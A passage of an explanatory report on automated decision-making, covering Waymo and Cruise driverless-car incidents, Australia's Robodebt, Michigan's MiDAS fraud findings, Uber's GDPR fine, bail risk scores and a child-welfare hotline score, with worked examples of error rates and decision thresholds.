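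Waymo updated its whole fleet by 17 November. Its safety chief told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the number of cars involved at 2,895. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that period. To show that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters in a row without a violation.

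A fleet-wide correction can also work as intended. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road in San Antonio but didn't stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company restricted driving in bad weather and sent an interim update to all 3,791 affected cars the same day. No authority could retrain that many human drivers in a day. The restriction was also easier to get right than the school bus correction, because it kept cars away from flooded roads instead of changing how they responded to them.

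Freeways have been harder for Waymo's cars. In June the company recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). It had already restricted freeway driving. In November, after a series of such incidents, California barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). The company also recalled its software for misreading police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo's safety comparison could not have predicted how its cars would do on freeways, because all the miles and crashes in it came from other roads.

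Two federal agencies are also investigating a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact, and it believes an attentive human driver could not have slowed as much. NHTSA is asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

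### When every car asks for help

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions across the city, and the company suspended its service. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo later said that they had passed through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant first, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

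Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute, which is plenty if 10 arrive. If a blackout raises arrivals to 200 a minute, 1,600 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last will take another 40 minutes to reach. Each car is being cautious, but together they block streets that fire engines need. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need to ask for help less often. More staff would also help, but few companies will pay for enough people to handle requests from a whole city at once.

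### The Cruise accident

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

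The car moved the second time because its fallback was to pull over, which is normally safer than standing in traffic. The software did this without detecting that a person was under the car, whereas almost any human driver would have got out to look.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's motor vehicle department said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over its reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report. General Motors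 stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

Except for those using insurance claims, all comparisons of driverless crashes with human ones depend on crash reports that the operators write themselves, and the best evidence is usually in the operator's own car. The penalty was small for General Motors, but losing the permits ended its driverless taxi business, which gives other operators a much stronger reason to report fully than the penalty does.

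### Where the taxis run, and who publishes mileage

American states decide whether a car may carry passengers without a driver, and their rules vary. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 taxis in 15 American cities and had just started in Las Vegas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo (2026) has announced that anyone in Houston can now order one of its taxis. Infobae reports that officials in some of the largest cities remain reluctant, citing disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. China and the United Arab Emirates have also allowed driverless taxis.

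Other American operators, such as Amazon's Zoox, must report their crashes but not their miles, and according to the IIHS only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, against Waymo's 64, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every operator to report its miles by month and place. Until it does, a state considering a new operator has no comparable crash rate for it and cannot use Waymo's record instead.

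## Benefit debts, fraud findings and account closures

A false debt is harder to detect than a car crash because it looks the same as a real debt to the agency that demands the money. The agency may never notice the mistake unless the person who gets the letter can disprove it. Australia and Michigan both used software to accuse benefit claimants of owing money, and left it largely to the claimants to find the errors. European law tries to prevent such failures by requiring human involvement in most automated decisions with serious effects. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking that rule.

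### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services piloted in 2015 and ran until 2019. It was meant to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Australians on unemployment or student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only annual figures, so the department's software had to convert them into fortnightly ones.

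1. The software compared a person's annual pay, according to the tax office, with the earnings they had reported while on benefits.
2. If the figures didn't fit, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the annual figure online.
3. If the person didn't reply, or gave no fortnightly details, the software spread the pay evenly over the year, or over the dates the employer had given.
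4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
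| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay assumed by the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed pay | Not relevant, as she made no claim | A$50 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Confirming the annual figure of A$26,000 wouldn't have helped her, because it was correct.

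Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people usually claim benefits when their pay is low, so their annual average tends to be higher than what they earned in the fortnights when they claimed. The errors therefore mostly created debts rather than cancelling out across the population. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

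### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs that had ended five or six years earlier. The number of checks started rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

This reversed the legal position, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The department could claim money back only if it was satisfied that the person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and neither an annual average nor a recipient's silence could show that. Some people never replied because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department marked files to keep vulnerable people out of the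 scheme, but these markers often lapsed. It also passed some debts to private collectors.

The government conceded a test case in November 2019. It had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government agreed in a 2020 settlement to refund more than A$720 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. New evidence later reopened the case, and the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including costs, on 23 June 2026. The latest compensation covers about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more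 than A$2.4 billion.

Refunds couldn't undo all the harm from the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The commission therefore recommended that any proposal put to ministers include the legal advice on whether it needs new legislation.

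Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme. Several members of the tribunal that heard them rejected debts based on averaging, but the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these first-stage decisions, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The commission recommended publishing such decisions in future and creating a system for bringing the important ones to senior officials. It also recommended that departments publish the rules their software follows, so that outsiders can check them.

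Australian law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. The calculation would have been unlawful even if a clerk had done it by hand. Automation let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and removed the staff who might have asked an employer for the missing payslips.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), that could decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud.

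The process began when the claimant's information conflicted with the employer's, for example about wages or why a job had ended. MiDAS often had only the total pay for a quarter, which it spread evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight without work. The system then sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat the silence as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

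State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment, so a person accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the head of the department in charge said she couldn't lower the penalty without a change in the law.

According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), a first review, made public in December 2016, found that 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings the computer had made alone, or 93%, were wrong. This is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it covers only one large batch of decisions. The agency's later review of the whole period found a somewhat lower error rate. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination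 cases* (2017) gives the results for cases in which nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or about 70%, and began refunding more than $20.8 million. The state later agreed to a further $20 million class action settlement, which a judge approved in 2024.

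In most of the cases where a fraud finding was reversed, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud. A mismatch between two records is evidence of an overpayment, but it doesn't show whether the person lied or misunderstood a form. If claimants had only had to repay the overpayment, with no penalty, the same error would have cost them far less.

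### What investigators and appeals changed

The 44% in the table suggests that human involvement helped, but investigators may have received different kinds of case, so the comparison can't show how much. Even 44% is a very high error rate. GovTech reports that the agency reviewed about 28,000 findings in which people had played some part. By May 2017 it had looked at 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, the same mistake as in Australia. An investigator who sees only the quarterly total can't tell which weeks somebody worked any better than the software can.

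The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and since then only trained staff have made them. Its decisions were still unreliable. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. The agency's overall error rate was probably lower, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case and hearings often bring out new facts.

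A change in who had to supply the missing evidence made more difference in the review. After the US Department of Labor rejected the averaging of quarterly wages, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer provided the pay for each week. The agency said it was often hard to persuade employers to do this. When an employer didn't reply, the accusation failed, whereas under the original process the claimant's failure to reply had helped to prove it.

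The Michigan figures also show how little protection a right of appeal can give. Claimants had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, and the review covered another 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. Only about 7% of the findings had been appealed, although most of the others were wrong, so a low number of appeals is not evidence that an automated system is accurate.

### Which decisions the law lets software take

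Legislators have used several tests to decide when software may act alone.

| Where | When software may decide alone | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | A decision with serious effects on a person needs a contract that makes automation necessary, a law that allows it, or explicit consent | Since May 2018 |
| German public authorities | A legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have no discretion | Since January 2017 |
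| Canadian federal government | The decision must be at one of the two lower levels of impact | Since April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020 |
| United Kingdom | Generally allowed with safeguards, but with stricter limits for sensitive data | Since February 2026 |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. When a company relies on a contract or consent to justify such a decision, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that permits such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

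In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that Green had found in the word "solely". It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal was not yet law when the authority fined Uber.

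Britain has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition on solely automated significant decisions that the country had inherited from the EU. An organisation can now automate most such decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what that means. This approach makes sense for small decisions that are easy to reverse, but it relies on people to object, and few of those accused in Michigan did.

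Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act rules out full automation if an official would have discretion over what to do or room for judgment in assessing the facts. For example, if another law allowed automation, software could issue a parking permit to anyone who lives on a street, but it couldn't decide whether someone's hardship justifies an exception.

Robodebt shows the limit of this test. The scheme might have passed the no-discretion part of the German rule, because working out a benefit from known fortnightly pay requires no discretion. The scheme failed because the department didn't have the fortnightly pay. The German rule also requires a legal provision permitting the automation, and that requirement would have been more useful if it had made legislators look at how the calculation worked.

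German law has separate rules for tax and social benefits that deal with missing facts more directly. Tax offices can issue an assessment automatically when nothing in the case calls for an official. But if a taxpayer writes an explanation in a special text field, the return goes to a person, so people can report unusual facts that should change the decision but that the form doesn't ask about. Officials must also examine a random sample of cases, which can reveal errors that nobody has complained about.

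Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making limits automation according to how much harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I effects are small, brief and reversible, while Level IV effects are very serious and irreversible. Software can decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Reversibility is a sensible test, since a late permit does less lasting damage than a deportation. However, the department scores its own system, and one that regarded a benefit debt as easy to refund might give Robodebt too low a score by overlooking harms that a refund can't reverse, such as an eviction.

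These tests measure different things, so a decision can pass one and fail another. None of them directly requires an organisation to show that its system's error rate is low enough. They are therefore easier to apply before anyone has collected error data, but a system can pass all of them and still make poor decisions.

### What Uber's reviewers would have had to do

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, handled the Uber case because the company has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The authority's decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises its findings. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible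 fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and it could close an account permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers then lost their income from Uber, and the company hadn't told them enough about how it made these decisions.

The French regulator worked with the Dutch one on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the closures counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Temporary closures counted too. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that some of the suspected frauds were detours to raise the fare, or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete.

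Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Even if Uber is right about permanent closures, the temporary suspensions could still break the law if they cost drivers enough income. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

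The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, where the maximum was 4%. The authority didn't have to prove that any particular driver was innocent. A perfectly accurate system could still have broken Article 22, because the rule protects a person's right to have a human consider their case as well as their right to a correct result.

Having an employee click "approve" wouldn't have solved the problem, because human involvement can't be merely symbolic. EU guidelines quoted by Zwenne (2022) treat software's output as a recommendation if a person reviews it and considers other factors in making the final decision. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority added in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

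In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained how qualified the staff were or shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two of the drivers the information it owed them about the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

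Suppose that Uber's software flags a driver for a detour of four kilometres. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score can do little but accept it. To review the case meaningfully, the reviewer would need the route, information about road closures, the driver's explanation, enough time to consider them and the power to leave the account open. The review should also happen before the account is closed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." An appeal after a week without work can restore the account, but the driver may not recover the lost income.

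Software can still help choose which cases people examine. In its advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a special law if a person then makes a meaningful assessment and the body has checked beforehand for discrimination. Selecting will be harder to distinguish from deciding here than in the Uber case, where the authority found that nobody was involved.

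EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write a stricter rule for platforms into national law. The Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. It has no equivalent rule for opening an account, so a platform could still automate approvals.

### Automating approvals but not refusals

Estonia has used automation in this way for family benefits since 2019. When parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Board's software finds it in the population register, works out which benefits the family can have and sends the parents an offer. They confirm it and say where to send the money, without filling in an application. The facts the system needs, such as the child's date of birth and the number of siblings, are usually already in the register. No scandal comparable to Robodebt has come to light. That is weaker evidence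 of safety than a measured error rate, but the worst likely mistakes are much milder than Robodebt's.

New Zealand's injury insurer, described earlier, also automates only approvals. Canada's immigration department uses software to approve the eligibility part of simple visitor visa applications, but officers carry out the security checks and only an officer can refuse an application. Under Germany's data protection law, insurers can automate a decision on a claim more freely when they grant what the customer asked for.

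Chow's rule shows why this arrangement is often safer. If an official's review of a claim costs $20 and a wrong approval costs the agency $500, the software should approve a claim without review only when the chance of error is below 4%. If a wrong refusal costs a family $5,000 because they fall behind on rent, the limit for an automatic refusal is 0.4%. Under the rule of three, an agency needs about 75 error-free cases to show that it meets the first limit and about 750 to show that it meets the second.

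People whom the software doesn't approve still need some protection under this arrangement. They wait longer, and an official who knows that the software didn't approve a claim may treat that as a reason to refuse it. If the software readily approves people with steady jobs but not those with irregular ones, people with irregular jobs will face more questions and delays even though no computer has refused them. The agency should therefore compare waiting times and final refusals between groups, as well as check a sample of the approvals. Estonian parents whose child is missing from the register also need a way to apply, because they might otherwise wait for an offer that never comes.

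A favourable decision can also become an unfavourable one later. Many of the people accused in Michigan had first received benefits they weren't entitled to. If an agency approves a claim within seconds and demands the money back three years later, it has only postponed the harm, and the family has probably spent the money by then. An agency that automates approvals should pay for its mistakes when the claimant told the truth, or at least have a person examine the evidence before it asks for repayment.

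It is not always clear which decision is the favourable one. Paying child benefit to one family takes almost nothing from another, but when a city has 100 subsidised flats, approving one applicant means turning away someone else. Leaving an Uber account open is good for the driver, but not for a passenger whom that driver has threatened. After a threat, an automatic suspension for a few hours may be justified until a person can investigate, but a decision about low ratings for conversation or an untidy car can wait until someone has read the file.

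## Bail and child-protection screening

A bail judge has to predict whether somebody arrested today will come back to court, and the person answering a child-abuse hotline has to predict whether a child is in danger. Old payslips could have settled most Robodebt disputes, but no record can settle what a defendant will do. The case for automating both decisions is that statistical models often predict such things better than people do. However, better prediction doesn't settle how much risk justifies jailing someone, or whether people facing jail are entitled to have a human decide. In the courts and the hotline that researchers have studied, a person still makes the final decision.

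### Predicting who will come back to court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return, attach conditions, demand money as a guarantee (cash bail) or order detention. Defendants who can't pay cash bail usually stay in jail.

Bail law mostly requires a judge to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. This is an unusually narrow question for a judge, who at sentencing has to weigh punishment against mercy. Courts and police record missed court dates and new crimes, so researchers can train a model to predict them.

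In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied New York City records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Their model used age, current charges and criminal record to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. They then simulated a rule that releases a chosen number of defendants, starting with those at the lowest estimated risk.

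In a simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% when the rule jailed as many people as the judges had. With crime held at the judges' level, the rule jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the rule could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results depend on what the people in jail would have done if they had been released.

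### The outcomes nobody observes

Suppose the model gives a man a 10% chance of missing court if released, but the judge jails him. Nobody can then check whether he would have appeared. Released defendants with the same record are an imperfect comparison, because the judge may have known something that isn't in the data. For example, if the man told the court that he planned to leave the country, he was much more likely to miss court than his record alone would indicate.

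Differences between judges partly solve this missing-outcome problem. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each see 100 people.

| Who goes free | Number released | Number who miss court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lenient judge's choice | 90 | 18 |
| The strict judge's choice | 80 | 14 |
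| The lenient judge's 90, minus the 10 whom the model ranks as riskiest | 80 | 12 |

The last two rows show the same number of people released, but the model's choice of whom to release leads to fewer missed court dates. Nobody has to guess any outcomes, because everyone in the last row was actually released.

This method can show whom the lenient judge should have jailed, but not what the other 10 defendants would have done if she had released them. A rule that ranks all defendants from scratch would release some of those 10, so the headline figures still rely partly on how released people with similar records behaved.

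### Judges who overrule a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received risk scores and could overrule them. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. The data run from 2016 to early 2020.

A judge may overrule a score simply because she is more willing to take risks, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. Let $M_j$ be the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. Let $M_{s(j)}$ be the share who would do so if the score alone chose the same number of people to release. The effect of the judge's discretion is

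$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

If $\Delta_j$ is positive, the score would have chosen better. But some of the people it would have released were in jail, so the missing-outcome problem returns. Angelova and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved by extending the pattern across judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-score defendants see a misconduct rate of 12%, those who release 90% see 14%, and those who release 95% see 15%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group.

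On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the score. Across all judges, discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The findings held up when the researchers drew the line in different ways, but they depend on drawing one. If the researchers had assumed only the best or worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

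The remaining 10% of judges beat the score on both accuracy and fairness. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, none of which the score includes. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted after hearing about another defendant's arrest for serious violence while awaiting trial, jailing more low-risk people with no detectable change in misconduct.

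Poor feedback may explain some of these mistakes, since a bail judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary people matched an algorithm at predicting reoffending under the conditions of an earlier experiment, in which participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets, by an especially large margin when people got no such feedback.

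The economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reports. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure from the other city.

A court could let only the better judges overrule the score, but it would first have to identify them, and judges' experience and politics wouldn't help. It would have to measure each judge's overrides across many cases and trust the same extrapolation.

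### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk-scoring tool that many American courts use. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. They analysed 1,891 first arrests.

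Because selection was random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases three more of these people per hundred when she sees the PSA, she must be demanding cash unnecessarily from three fewer. The researchers can therefore measure how the PSA changed the judge's errors without knowing how many unnecessary demands she made in total.

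The PSA made the judge agree with its recommendation somewhat more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but her error rate didn't change.

The algorithm did not decide any case in the trial on its own. But the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could calculate the best and worst results it might have produced where it disagreed with the judge. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. It would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

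These results don't directly contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges with a score at the same release rate. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail in about 37%, while the judge required cash bail in about 25%. A score that ranked defendants by risk as well as the judge did could still make more errors by recommending cash bail for too many of them. The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting the county's existing recommendations take effect automatically, but weaker evidence that the judge is better at telling who is riskier.

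### A wrong score on the child-abuse hotline

American hotlines receive more than 4 million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 of them. It can't investigate every call, and an investigation is a serious burden on a family, but a child can die if the county doesn't investigate.

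Since August 2016, the county's hotline staff have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. Software calculates it from public records, including earlier contact with child welfare services, criminal justice and behavioural health care. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether somebody will call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

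For a time, a fault caused some database searches to return zeros instead of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done when the displayed score was wrong.

| What staff saw | Share of calls they sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| A "mandatory" label, whether right or wrong | 66% |
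| A "mandatory" label that the correct score didn't justify | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about as often whether the displayed score was high or low. Visits to the families supported these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

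Staff could do this because they had information from outside the faulty calculation. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. Michigan's fraud investigators, by contrast, often saw only the same quarterly wage totals as the software.

The staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. They may have read the file and formed their own view, which would have protected families just as well. New staff who learn the job with a score on the screen might be less likely to form their own view. Staff also still investigated 57% of the calls with an unjustified "mandatory" label, so the protection was incomplete, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

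The score probably helped too. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it started using the score, but the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%. Other changes could explain part of that rise. The reason to keep staff in this decision is that they can catch faults in the score, not that they would decide better without it.

### How much risk justifies jail

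A perfect estimate of risk still wouldn't tell a judge whom to jail. Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved well does harm $D$, and misconduct that jail would have prevented does harm $C$. If $p$ is the chance of misconduct, jail does less harm on average when

$$pC > (1-p)D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{D}{C+D}.$$

If jailing someone needlessly is as harmful as misconduct by someone released, the judge should jail only people with more than a 50% chance of misconduct. If misconduct is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%. For 100 defendants who each have a 30% chance, releasing everyone leads to about 30 cases of misconduct, while jailing everyone means holding about 70 people needlessly. Two judges could agree on these figures and still make opposite decisions because they weigh the two harms differently.

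The best argument for a low threshold is that the victim of a violent crime never agreed to the risk, and nobody can undo the injury. The argument for a high threshold is that the defendant hasn't been convicted, and the state itself does the harm when it jails people who would have done nothing wrong. A missed court date is a weaker reason for jail, since a reminder or a lift might prevent it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, suggested that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful.

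Places also differ greatly in how they set the threshold. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Utah trial of the same score, with 9,855 cases, in which judges were harsher than the recommendations. When they didn't see the PSA, they demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 53% of all cases.

Imai and colleagues also object that ordinary risk scores estimate only what would happen if a judge released someone. If two defendants each have a 40% risk, cash bail might prevent one from reoffending but make no difference to the other. It could also make some people more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. The judge can't tell from the scores which of the two defendants there is a reason to hold.

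Software applies the same threshold until somebody changes it, which is an advantage because judges' thresholds can shift for poor reasons. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Publishing the threshold would let voters debate it openly, though an elected official could still lower it after one notorious crime.

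### When fairness measures conflict

COMPAS, a commercial risk score, became the best-known example of a dispute about fairness. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) explains that the news organisation ProPublica found the score's overall error rate in Broward County, Florida, to be similar for black and white defendants. But among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

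A score can be equally reliable for two groups and still lead to very different treatment of their members. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in Group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in Group B do. Suppose also that in both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 10% of those with a low score do.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score, reoffend | 36 | 12 |
| High score, don't reoffend | 24 | 8 |
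| Low score, reoffend | 4 | 8 |
| Low score, don't reoffend | 36 | 72 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people who don't reoffend but have a high score | 40% | 10% |

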